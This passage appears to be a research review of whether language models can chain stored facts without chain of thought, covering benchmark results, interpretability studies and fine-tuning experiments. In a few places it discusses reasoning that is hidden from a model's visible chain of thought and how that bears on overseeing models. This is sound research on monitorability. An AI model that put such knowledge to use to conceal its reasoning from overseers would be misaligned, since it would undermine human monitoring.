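That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in computer code. Filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but the gain depended on the model, the task and the kind of filler. With Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that lowered multiplication accuracy most when the prompt contained no worked examples raised it most when the prompt contained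 ten. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so those positions had no access to the problem and could not have been processing it. None of these tasks involves chaining stored facts, so the results don't establish why filler helps with multi-hop questions.

The Gemini figures are also uncertain because Google provides no way to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. To work around this, the tester showed the model 20 solved examples, started its answer for it, and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. The model might still have occasionally reasoned without the tester seeing it, which would inflate its scores. The tester put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%. One reason to doubt that there was one is that Gemini 3 Pro failed on four-hop questions,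 which hidden reasoning should have made easy.

Supplying the facts in the prompt made the task far easier. Opus 4.5 received a table for each hop, such as a list of years with the physics laureate for each, with the question and tables repeated. It answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of those with four hops. Although the model only had to match strings of text, the result shows that it has enough layers for three or four lookups in a row. Its trouble with stored facts must therefore have a more specific cause than too few layers, such as where the facts are stored or what form the bridge takes.

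### A prediction about composing facts

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to have trouble combining facts without chain of thought. He posted a question about it on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought* asks whether, by 2026, a model could give the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. The model had to be recognisably a transformer, and its prompt could not include examples of similar questions. Its answer had to be right at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most likely next token.

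Gao's prediction failed on this question. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the right answer 128 times out of 128, at a temperature that allows some randomness. Gemini 3 Pro was given examples first, which the rules forbid, but Opus 4.5 was not. The prediction market was still open in September 2026, with the odds of a yes at 68%. Subramani, who reported those odds, guessed that Gao might not have had time to settle it and noted that such a result is hard to verify.

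The uranium question isn't really two-hop, because neither fact depends on the other. A model can retrieve both at once and then add them. In a harder version that does require a chain, Gao asked models to name the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed on all 128 attempts.

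Larger sets of similar questions show the same drop. Opus 4.5 gave the correct sum of two facts 85.7% of the time, but correctly named the element with that atomic number only 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Both models surely know the periodic table, so nearly all the added difficulty comes from using a number the model has just computed for the last retrieval.

### GPT-6 Astra

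The newest figures for a frontier model come from September 2026, when Rohan Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times, for 540 answers per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. There seem to be no comparable tests yet of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Four of the prompts form a series. The longest asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To find the inventor, the model has to go from Albert Einstein to the city of his birth, from there to the longest river that flows through it, then to the last national capital downstream and the inventor who gave that capital's airport its name. Each of the other prompts supplies one more of the intermediate answers:

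| The question starts from | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The count treats the airport and its namesake as one step and includes a letter-counting step, which doesn't retrieve a stored fact. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops when at least one of them needs a fairly obscure fact, while Sol can handle two or three.

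Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, which suggests that it usually goes through the steps, or at least can't easily ignore them. A model could in principle skip part of the chain, because few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, and the end of the question might be enough to identify the inventor without Einstein, Ulm or the Danube. But a model that relied on this shortcut should do equally well on all four versions.

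Accuracy depends on more than the length of the chain. In another prompt, the models had to name a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right every time, even when the prompt described the grain by way of Japan's flag and national drink. Sol scored 0% on the first version and 5% on the second. Astra's accuracy may have held up because the extra hops use very well-known facts.

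Subramani calls the test unsystematic. Running a prompt 20 or 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that prompt, but 24 prompts are too few to give a general success rate. The difference between 62% and 70% in the table could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the two models differ, since the gap between them is large and always favors the same model.

Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, as Simon Willison found when he tried, so Subramani told it to give the answer as its first token to prevent it from reasoning first. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. Subramani adds that Astra often got the hardest questions wrong, which would be strange if it had been using hidden reasoning. He had earlier suspected that Astra's results on other tests came from seeing the problems in training, but he wrote many of these questions himself. He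 now leans towards an explanation based on Astra's reported looped design, which Sebastian Raschka discusses.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, also from September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100% on 1,000 chained lookup problems from an existing benchmark, with up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Astra fails on much shorter chains in Subramani's test, so the number of hops can't be the only thing that limits it. Filler still helped it on competition mathematics, where counting to 500 raised its 77% score by about 12 points.

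The same work estimates that Astra can complete, without chain of thought, about half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. That range is rough because Astra scored almost perfectly on so many of the tests that the estimate relies on the assumption that it would fail a set of longer, hypothetical ones. Yet Subramani thinks that someone who knew the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer any of the factual questions Astra got wrong. Chaining stored facts without writing out the steps is therefore still unusually hard for a model, compared with other problems that take people equally long.

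## What happens inside a model when it answers a two-hop question?

If a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, the answer alone doesn't show whether it retrieved the bridge, Lennon, or took a shortcut. Yang and colleagues chose their SOCRATES questions to leave little room for shortcuts. Other researchers look inside the model as it answers. They have found the bridge in the model's internal vectors for many questions, and in some cases they could change the answer by changing the bridge. They have also seen correct answers without finding a bridge, and in one closely studied case a model used both the bridge and a shortcut at once.

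### Reading a model's internal vectors

The logit lens is the simplest method. Researchers apply the model's output layer to a vector from an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there. If "John" ranks near the top of the resulting predictions for a vector at "Imagine", the vector probably carries information about Lennon.

The output layer scores single tokens, so researchers usually search only for the first token of a name, such as "John", which many names share. The method also assumes that a middle layer represents Lennon in the same form as the last layer does, but this can be false. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

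*Patchscopes* (2024) introduced a method that can recover whole names. Researchers copy a vector from the original question into a second prompt and let the model continue writing. Biran and colleagues used a second prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with the letter "x". They replaced the vector for "x" with one from the original question. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the vector encoded him.

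This often works in early layers where the logit lens finds nothing. But the copied vector passes through more layers in the second prompt, and those layers might complete a retrieval that the model had only started when processing the original question. Biran and colleagues also used a lenient test. They inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt, let the model write three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them named the entity. A bridge may therefore look readable in an earlier layer than the one where the model could use it.

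Neither method shows whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the vector, for example by patching in one from another question, and see what happens to the answer.

### The bridge first, then the answer

Before 2024, researchers had traced a precise route from the question to the bridge to the answer only in small models trained on synthetic data. Biran and colleagues looked for it in six pretrained models, using between 172 and 656 correctly answered questions for each. They examined two positions: the end of "Imagine", where the description of the bridge is complete, and "is", where the model predicts the answer. They found the following sequence:

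1. The bridge becomes readable at "Imagine", in roughly the first third of the layers.
2. Attention carries information from "Imagine" to "is".
3. The answer becomes readable at "is", usually near the middle of the model.

The table gives the average layer at which each step first showed up:

| Model | Layers | Bridge at "Imagine" | Information moves | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 |
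| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 |

The order is the same in all six models. However, the bridge was readable at "Imagine" in only 46% to 75% of these questions. Some of the rest may have had no bridge to read, but the method can also miss what is there, since it failed to find the answer at "is" in 14% to 29% of the questions even though the model then gave that answer.

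The evidence for the middle step is less specific. Biran and colleagues blocked attention from "Imagine" to "is" in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They also searched for the bridge at "is". At least one of these tests was positive for 78% to 97% of the questions. But blocking attention would also make the answer wrong if the model needed only the song's title at "is", so a positive result doesn't always mean that Lennon's identity moved there.

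The timing at "is" fits this sequence poorly. If the model received Lennon at that position and then looked up Ono, Lennon should become readable there first. But in three of the four Llama models, the bridge became readable there later on average than the answer, at layer 35 compared with layer 31 in Llama 3 70B. This comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of questions. The model may also start the second hop before it reaches "is". When it processes "Imagine", it has already read "the spouse of the performer of", so it has all the information it needs to retrieve Ono there.

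### Stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second

In an earlier study, Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately in Llama 2, using 45,595 questions of 52 types. For the first hop, they compared "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with a version that named "Thriller" instead. They used the logit lens at the end of the song's title to check whether "Superstition" made Stevie Wonder's name more likely. Because the title alone might have this effect, they also kept the song and changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist".

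For the second hop, they nudged the internal vector in the direction that made Stevie Wonder's name more likely. If the model uses the bridge, its predictions should then move closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each test came out as expected, at the best layer for each model:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
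| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models did better on the first hop, retrieving Stevie Wonder, but not on the second, using him to find his mother. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the compositionality gap did not narrow with size in GPT-3. In the 7B model, both hops gave the expected result for at most 46% of questions, compared with 25% by chance.

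The results varied widely between kinds of questions, which the averages don't show. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 kinds gave strong evidence of both hops. Questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its president gave such evidence in all three models. Countries were also by far the easiest bridges in the later SOCRATES tests, which used a quite different method.

The second-hop test checks only whether a tiny nudge moves the predictions in the right direction, so a barely noticeable improvement counts as much as a large one. A score of 61% therefore doesn't mean that the bridge determines the answer to 61% of the questions. But Yang and colleagues looked for the effect in one layer at a time and at one position, so they may have missed chaining that is more spread out.

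The two studies also seem to disagree about where the first hop happens. In Llama 2 7B, the first-hop signal in Yang and colleagues' test was strongest in layer 31 of 32 when they changed the song, whereas Biran and colleagues could read the bridge around layer 9. Most of this difference is probably due to the tools. The logit lens can detect a name only once it is in a form that the output layer can read, and a bridge may be present long before that. The layer where a model appears to resolve the bridge therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

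### Back-patching and the order of the layers

Biran and colleagues also studied questions where a model knew both facts but failed to combine them. The bridge was still readable at "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of these failures, so many of them can't be due to a missing first hop. But in four of the six models, the bridge became readable at a later layer than in correctly answered questions. The difference was largest in Llama 3 8B, where the bridge became readable at layer 11.9 in the failures and 8.9 in the correct answers.

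If the model retrieves Lennon too late, the layers that hold the fact about his spouse may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They ran a question once and saved a vector from a later layer, then ran the question again and put that vector into an earlier layer at the same position. The model could then process Lennon with layers that it had already passed in the first run.

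Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. In terms of the lookup-table model, a repaired question suggests that the language model had both facts and a usable vector for the bridge, and that only the order was wrong. If the bridge's two codes had been completely mismatched, the repair should have failed, because the earlier layers wouldn't have been able to use the vector.

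That range may well overstate how many failures come from layer order, though. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any combination of a later and an earlier layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, which gives it many chances to get the right answer by luck. They also say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

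Back-patching might also correct an answer because it gives the model extra layers of processing, even if the facts were already in the right order. For facts learned in fine-tuning, order is not the only obstacle. Balesni and colleagues forced a model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, and the model still couldn't combine them.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies a single two-hop question in much more detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the bridge is Texas.

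The researchers analysed the answer by building an attribution graph, a method that *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes in full. A model's neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a replacement for the model's MLPs that is made of features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer, discard the weak connections and group similar features. The result is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. Because the diagram describes the replacement, they check it by changing the same features in the real model.

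In the graph for Dallas, features for the city activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" separately activate others that lead the model to name a capital. The Texas and "name a capital" features then together promote Austin. The graph also contains a weaker connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps and takes a shortcut at the same time.

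Their best evidence for the two steps comes from swapping one state's features for another's. They took the California features from the same question about Oakland, then, in the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered Sacramento, even though the prompt still said Dallas. A direct link from Dallas to Austin alone would not explain that answer, so the later layers must have been able to find the capital of whichever state they received.

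The swap doesn't measure how much the direct connection normally contributes. Lindsey and colleagues chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features, and a strong enough change could overwhelm the direct connection even if it matters a lot in ordinary use. One question also can't establish how often Haiku chains facts. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They present the examples as proof that a mechanism exists in particular cases.

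### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model works through a question one hop at a time, the bridge should become readable before the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using Patchscopes on questions of two to four hops. They included only questions where the model answered each hop correctly on its own and also answered the full question correctly.

On two-hop questions, Llama 3 on average resolved the bridge before the answer, as expected. The bridge became readable at the subject's name at an average layer of 4.6, and the answer became readable at the final position at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions the order flipped, with the final answer becoming readable at an average layer of 4.2 and the first bridge at 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this reversal layer-order inversion.

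The same pattern shows up in individual questions. Among those where both the first bridge and the answer were readable, the answer became readable first in 37% of two-hop questions, even though the two-hop averages appear to follow the expected order. The share was 46% for three-hop questions and 70% for four-hop questions.

Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many likely entities at once, at several positions, and that attention in the deeper layers selects the answer. The wording of a question could then bring up a plausible answer at the final position before the model has worked through the chain, which they compare to intuition. They also suggest that back-patching might work by strengthening this early recall of the answer instead of correcting the order of the hops.

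One experiment tested whether the early recall matters by disrupting the early layers at the last few positions of the question. In GPT-J, this reduced the probability of the right answer more than disrupting the subject's position did. In Llama 3, the stronger of the two models, it had much less effect than disrupting the subject's position.

The inversion itself warrants caution because Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, where the model may respond to an uninformative vector by naming a common country or city that happens to match the answer. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of outputs most closely related to the question, the gap between the answer and the first bridge on Llama 3's four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. In GPT-J, the first bridge appeared well before the answer on average, even with four hops.

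The questions may also be too easy to guess. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41% (275 of 672) of the four-hop questions for which it knew each individual fact. On the four-hop questions that linked facts by number, far stronger models such as Gemini 3 Pro scored at or near chance. Many of Liu and colleagues' questions therefore probably allow shortcuts, which would make an answer appear before its bridge. Their results count against the claim that models always resolve hops in order, but they are weaker evidence about what models do without a shortcut.

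### Correct answers without a visible bridge

Sometimes the bridge doesn't seem to appear at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick, in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used the logit lens to follow Llama 3 3B through 12 two-step tasks that it could solve. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers, before the Spanish answer. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it produced correct years without the director's name ever becoming readable.

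In 82% of examples, the intermediate answer was either near the top of the logit lens ranking at some point or almost absent throughout. Whether it appeared had little to do with how well the model did on a task, so a model can answer correctly with or without the intermediate answer appearing.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found a possible reason in the model's embeddings why the intermediate answer is more visible in some tasks than in others. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the embedding of any input gives a result close to the output code of the right answer. If this worked for films and their directors' birth years, the model could go from film to year by adding that vector, without first finding the director. The better a fixed vector fitted a task, the less visible the intermediate answer was. The fit accounted for about 65% of the variation in visibility between tasks, and results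 were similar in four other models. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the model computes its answers by adding a fixed vector.

The prompts may have encouraged direct answers. Each contained ten solved examples and a new input, such as a film title, but never mentioned directors or birth years. Khandelwal and Pavlick left the relations out to avoid pushing the model towards two steps. A question that spells out both relations, like the one about "Imagine", might produce a visible bridge more often.

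It is also hard to prove that a bridge is absent, because the director may have been present in a form that the logit lens can't read. A variant of Patchscopes gave broadly similar results, but with that method the fit of the shift accounted for only 30% of the variation between tasks.

### Does a readable bridge show that the model uses it?

Being able to read the bridge entity from a model's hidden state doesn't by itself show that the model uses it. A vector can encode the bridge, such as Lennon, without any later layer using it to retrieve the answer, Ono. Biran and colleagues could often read the bridge in questions that the model got wrong. Balesni and colleagues trained a model to make the bridge readable in a middle layer, and it still failed to combine facts it had learned in fine-tuning.

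A more convincing test is to replace the bridge and see whether the model gives the answer that matches the new one, as Haiku did when California replaced Texas. Khandelwal and Pavlick tried a similar test with opposites. They took the vector where the opposite of one word was most readable in the German version of the task and put it into the Spanish version for a different word. If the model used the vector as a bridge, it should have translated the new opposite into Spanish. The score for that answer rose by 0.20, but the score for the original answer fell by 0.95. The vector seems to have carried some usable information about the new word, but most of the effect was to disrupt the old answer. They couldn't use this test to check whether the model was using a hidden director in the film task, because that task had no partner that shared its first step.

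*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* shows how easily such disruption can be mistaken for evidence about content. In one of its questions, the bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar. Replacing the values of 12 neurons with those from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model answer Simba. The same procedure produced the bridge in 26 of 32 cases across three small models, while using 12 random neurons never did. These results look like strong evidence that the chosen neurons carry the bridge, but part of the effect didn't depend on Simba, because values from an unrelated two-hop question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer. In many cases, two separate subsets of the 12 neurons could each tip the model towards the bridge, so finding one effective group doesn't show that the model holds the information only there.

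In a simpler test with capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same for every country. The model relied on these neurons to answer, but they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital.

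## When do models fail to combine facts learned in fine-tuning?

It is hard to know what a model's training data contained about real people and places. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts and fine-tuning existing models on them, which means continuing the models' training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. They therefore knew which facts had appeared together in training and which had appeared only separately.

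*The Two-Hop Curse* (November 2024) reported that models could recall two newly learned facts but failed completely to combine them without chain of thought. Its 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, qualifies this conclusion because models can succeed when one of the two facts comes from pretraining.

### Two new facts

The first experiment used 693 invented triplets, each consisting of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. No earlier text could have linked Russ to a city called Showing, so the model couldn't get the answer from co-occurrence in its pretraining data.

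The training data included each fact in 30 wordings, to encourage the models to learn the fact instead of memorising a sentence. The two facts of a triplet never appeared in the same document. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with the steps written out. The models could have memorised those answers, so the test used the other 243 triplets, for which the training data included only the two separate facts.

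Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The models learned the individual facts and could answer the test questions when they first wrote down the spouse. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance, even though the prompt contained 20 solved examples and the researchers restricted the two open models' output to the possible answers.

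A model could make Showing somewhat more likely without ranking it first, and accuracy alone wouldn't reflect this partial success. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which falls as the model gives the correct answer more probability, and compared it with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. The two losses were about the same, meaning that a question about Russ made Showing no more likely than the birthplace of somebody else's spouse. A lookup table produces the same result when its two codes for the bridge are unrelated.

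The models can answer with chain of thought, so they must have stored both facts in the direction the question requires, and the wording of the question can't be the obstacle. The two-hop examples in training don't explain why the models fail to answer directly. With Llama 3 8B, Balesni and colleagues left out the examples with written steps, and then left out all two-hop examples. Both changes made the model much worse at answering with chain of thought, but its direct answers stayed at chance with every training mixture.

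### Does the order of the layers explain the failure?

If layer order were the only obstacle, accuracy should be about 50%, not zero, because facts stored at random depths would be in the right order for half of the triplets. If the model stores two copies of each fact at random depths, at least one copy of the first fact is in an earlier layer than a copy of the second five times out of six.

This argument depends on the facts being spread out. If fine-tuning put them all in the same few layers, the bridge might always appear too late, and order alone could explain a score near zero. Balesni and colleagues therefore controlled the order directly, in three stages:

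1. They taught the model the first-hop facts by changing only layers 0 to 12.
2. They taught it the second-hop facts by changing only layers 12 to 24.
3. They trained all layers on two-hop questions.

They ran the training stages twice to limit forgetting, and trained a control model in the same stages with all layers trainable. The model with the facts in the right order still couldn't combine them. The last stage could have moved some facts to other layers, but it is unlikely to have put every pair in the wrong order.

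In another attempt, they tried to make the bridge appear inside the model. They added a term to the training loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + c × bridge loss

where c sets how much the extra term counts. In Llama 3 8B, they applied it to the output of layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the description of the bridge. (In "the performer of Imagine", this would be the end of the word "Imagine".) One version of the bridge loss rewarded the model if the logit lens could read the bridge's name from the vector there. The other rewarded it for making that vector similar to the name's input embedding.

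Neither version raised accuracy on direct answers. The model learned to produce the right bridge for the training questions, where the extra loss fell to zero. But the bridge was hardly more readable than chance on the test questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a readable bridge would be enough to raise accuracy.

Even if the bridge had appeared, the extra loss would not have trained the model to use it for a second lookup. Balesni and colleagues suggest a loss that also encourages the model to make the final answer depend on the bridge's vector. They didn't try it because the calculation is difficult when training is spread over several processors.

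### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Models do better when both facts appear in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues trained models on texts that stated that Russ had married Hay and, in the next sentence, where Hay was born. The models could then answer two-hop questions directly at above-chance rates. They could also do so when both facts were in the prompt.

When both facts appear in the same training document, a correct answer doesn't show that the model chains two stored facts. "Russ" appears in the text before "Showing" as the model learns to predict "Showing" at the end of the second sentence, so training can strengthen a direct link from Russ to Showing. The model can then answer later without retrieving Hay. When the facts are in separate documents, the model never has to predict "Showing" from text that contains "Russ".

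Balesni and colleagues also tested the effect of placing other text between the two facts. Irrelevant details about Russ and Hay, such as their heights and their love of climbing, had little effect on Llama 3 8B. Facts about other couples had a larger effect. Accuracy was lower but still above chance with three other triplets in the document, and at chance with ten, although the loss remained slightly better than chance.

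These weaker successes could also come from guessing among the cities in a document. A document with three other triplets contains four cities, so a model that remembered which names and cities had appeared together, but not which city belonged with which name, could guess correctly 25% of the time. The study's accuracy in this setting was only about 5%, but a reader who informally repeated the experiment got about 25% with one random seed, which suggests that the result varies a lot between training runs.

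The 25% baseline may be too demanding, since it assumes the model perfectly recalls which cities were in the document. A fairer test would check whether the model outputs the correct city more often than each of the other three. One of the researchers agreed that they should have compared the results with such a baseline.

Shared documents also make it harder to interpret success on real facts, which is why Yang and colleagues screened the SOCRATES questions for them.

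### One new fact and one familiar fact

The final experiment joined a new fact to one that the model already knew. Balesni and colleagues built datasets that connect fictional people to real entities, such as a bridge where someone works. In an example quoted by Shi (2026) in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuning teaches the model which bridge Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works at, and the test question asks which city that bridge is in. The fine-tuning data don't link her to the city, so the model has to recall the bridge's location from pretraining.

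The average results were:

| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| First hop, learned in fine-tuning | over 99% |
| Second hop, known from pretraining | about 65% |
| Both hops, without chain of thought | about 20% |

Since the models almost always knew the first fact, a model that combined facts perfectly would have scored about 65%. The models scored a little under a third of that. Accuracy also varied widely with the kind of bridge and answer.

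Some correct answers could be guesses. A question about a bridge's city might lead a model to name a city with a famous bridge, regardless of which person the question is about. To check, Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss after shuffling answers within the same dataset. A model that guessed only from the type of question would do equally well on both. In many categories the models had a lower loss on the correct answers, so they must have used information about the particular person.

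This refutes the claim that language models can't combine separately learned facts in one forward pass. It also shows that learning a fact in fine-tuning doesn't prevent a model from using it as a first hop. The 2024 version of the study suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current models, which might make them easier to oversee. The 2025 version concludes that models can do latent two-hop reasoning, but how this ability changes with model size is unclear.

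The low score seems to replicate. Shi repeated the experiment with 18 of these datasets and got 17% for Llama 3 8B and 11% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly when the questions named the real entity. The two bridge losses from the earlier experiment made little difference in Llama, with scores between 16% and 22%. In Qwen, the scores ranged from 9% to 20%, depending on the loss and its weight.

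### When the new fact comes second

Balesni and colleagues tested new facts only as the first hop. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) also tested them as the second hop. For one set of questions, OLMo 7B learned in fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then had to name the language people speak in his city. For the other set, it learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The model succeeded at both.

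Feng and colleagues ranked a set of possible answers by the probability the model gave each one, and recorded the correct answer's rank, with 0 for first place. This is easier than producing the right answer from the whole vocabulary, so the results can't be compared directly with the 20% above. The model also generalised only at certain learning rates (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights), and they focused on the rates where it did so most reliably.

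They then kept some of the model's 32 layers fixed during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the correct two-hop answer, so lower is better:

| Layers kept fixed | New fact is the first hop | New fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model still recalled the new facts perfectly when either group of layers was frozen, so it could store them early or late. But it could hardly use a fact stored only in the late layers as the first hop, or one stored only in the earlier layers as the second. We would expect this if the model retrieves the two facts one after the other.

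If the right order is necessary but not sufficient, this result can be reconciled with Balesni and colleagues' finding that the right order didn't help. When one fact comes from pretraining, the model may already have everything else it needs, so success depends on where the new fact is stored. When both facts are new, something else is missing even if they are in the right order.

OLMo's results also weaken the idea that fine-tuning always stores facts in the wrong layers. When no layers were frozen, the same model could use new facts in either role, apparently because it had stored them at many depths.

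### What could be missing when both facts are new?

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the cause is the mismatch described earlier between how the model represents the bridge as an output and as an input. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes the output layer predict "Hay". But it learns to recall that Hay was born in Showing from a different vector, the one it produces when it reads Hay's name.

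The hypothesis fits most of these results. Chain of thought works because the written name supplies the right input vector. Training on both facts in the same document can work because the model may learn a direct link that doesn't involve the bridge entity. Putting the facts in the right layers doesn't help because the second lookup still receives the wrong vector.

It is less clear why the mismatch should disappear when the bridge is a real entity. The real entities had appeared in many pretraining texts, sometimes as the subject of a fact and sometimes as the object, which may have taught the model to connect the two roles. One of the researchers said they had no good explanation for the difference, but suggested that a bridge might have to occur in many facts in both roles, or in other two-hop questions.

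The experiments can't separate these possibilities, because a real bridge entity differs from an invented one in several ways. The model has already learned many facts about the real one, and may also have learned to combine the second fact with others. A useful test would be to teach the model two new facts about a familiar entity, for example that one fictional person works at the Golden Gate Bridge and that another has just become its chief engineer. If the model could combine them, familiarity with the entity would matter more than familiarity with either fact.

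Other explanations concern the facts more than the bridge. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* presents evidence that a transformer must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without chain of thought. If so, a model might fail because it has no second copy in a later layer. A missing copy can't easily explain the result of the experiment that put the second-hop facts in later layers from the start, unless those layers stored them in a form that only the bridge's written name could retrieve. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that the upper layers of small transformers trained from scratch had learned to output single facts, but not to retrieve a new fact from a bridge.

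Balesni and colleagues presented the mismatch as speculation and didn't compare the two vectors. Shi later examined the bridge's vectors in models of about the same size and found support for a version of the idea.

### How far the results reach

Fine-tuning on a few hundred invented families is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens. Balesni and colleagues reply that their 30 wordings gave the models some variety, and that the reversal curse occurs with facts from either kind of training. But their final experiment shows that the two kinds of training are only partly similar, since facts from pretraining can support two-hop answers that newly learned facts do not.

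The training settings also differed between the experiments. Llama 3 8B went through the data once in the first experiment, while the models in the last went through it 20 times, with a learning rate less than a tenth as high. Since Feng and colleagues found that generalisation depends on the learning rate, some of the difference between 0% and 20% might come from the settings. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because four models failed in the first experiment, including two fine-tuned through OpenAI's system with other settings.

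Models can also fail to combine real facts. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on questions about real facts from Biran and colleagues' dataset, counting only cases where the model knew both facts. Without chain of thought, many models got every question wrong in most categories. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* used number-based questions to show that newer models do much better with facts from pretraining, but that progress doesn't establish whether they can combine two facts they have just learned in fine-tuning.

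The result may also depend on the mix of training examples. In the first experiment, every bridge appeared in exactly two single facts and at most one two-hop question. Memorising one answer per bridge is easier than learning a general way to combine facts, so the training may have put too little pressure on the model to learn to combine them. Balesni and colleagues did not vary the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts, and they acknowledge that a different ratio might have produced chaining, as it has in small transformers. They also note that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a more favourable ratio.

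## Why do newly learned facts fail to combine, and can training fix it?

Balesni and colleagues suspected that newly learned facts fail to combine because the vector a fine-tuned model produces for the bridge entity doesn't match the one it computes when the entity's name appears in the input. Shi has since measured such a mismatch and trained models to remove it, though only for bridge entities the models had already learned. Other researchers attribute the failure to the layers in which fine-tuning stores a fact, or to too little training in using the fact as a step towards another answer.

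### Changing one fact in a trained model

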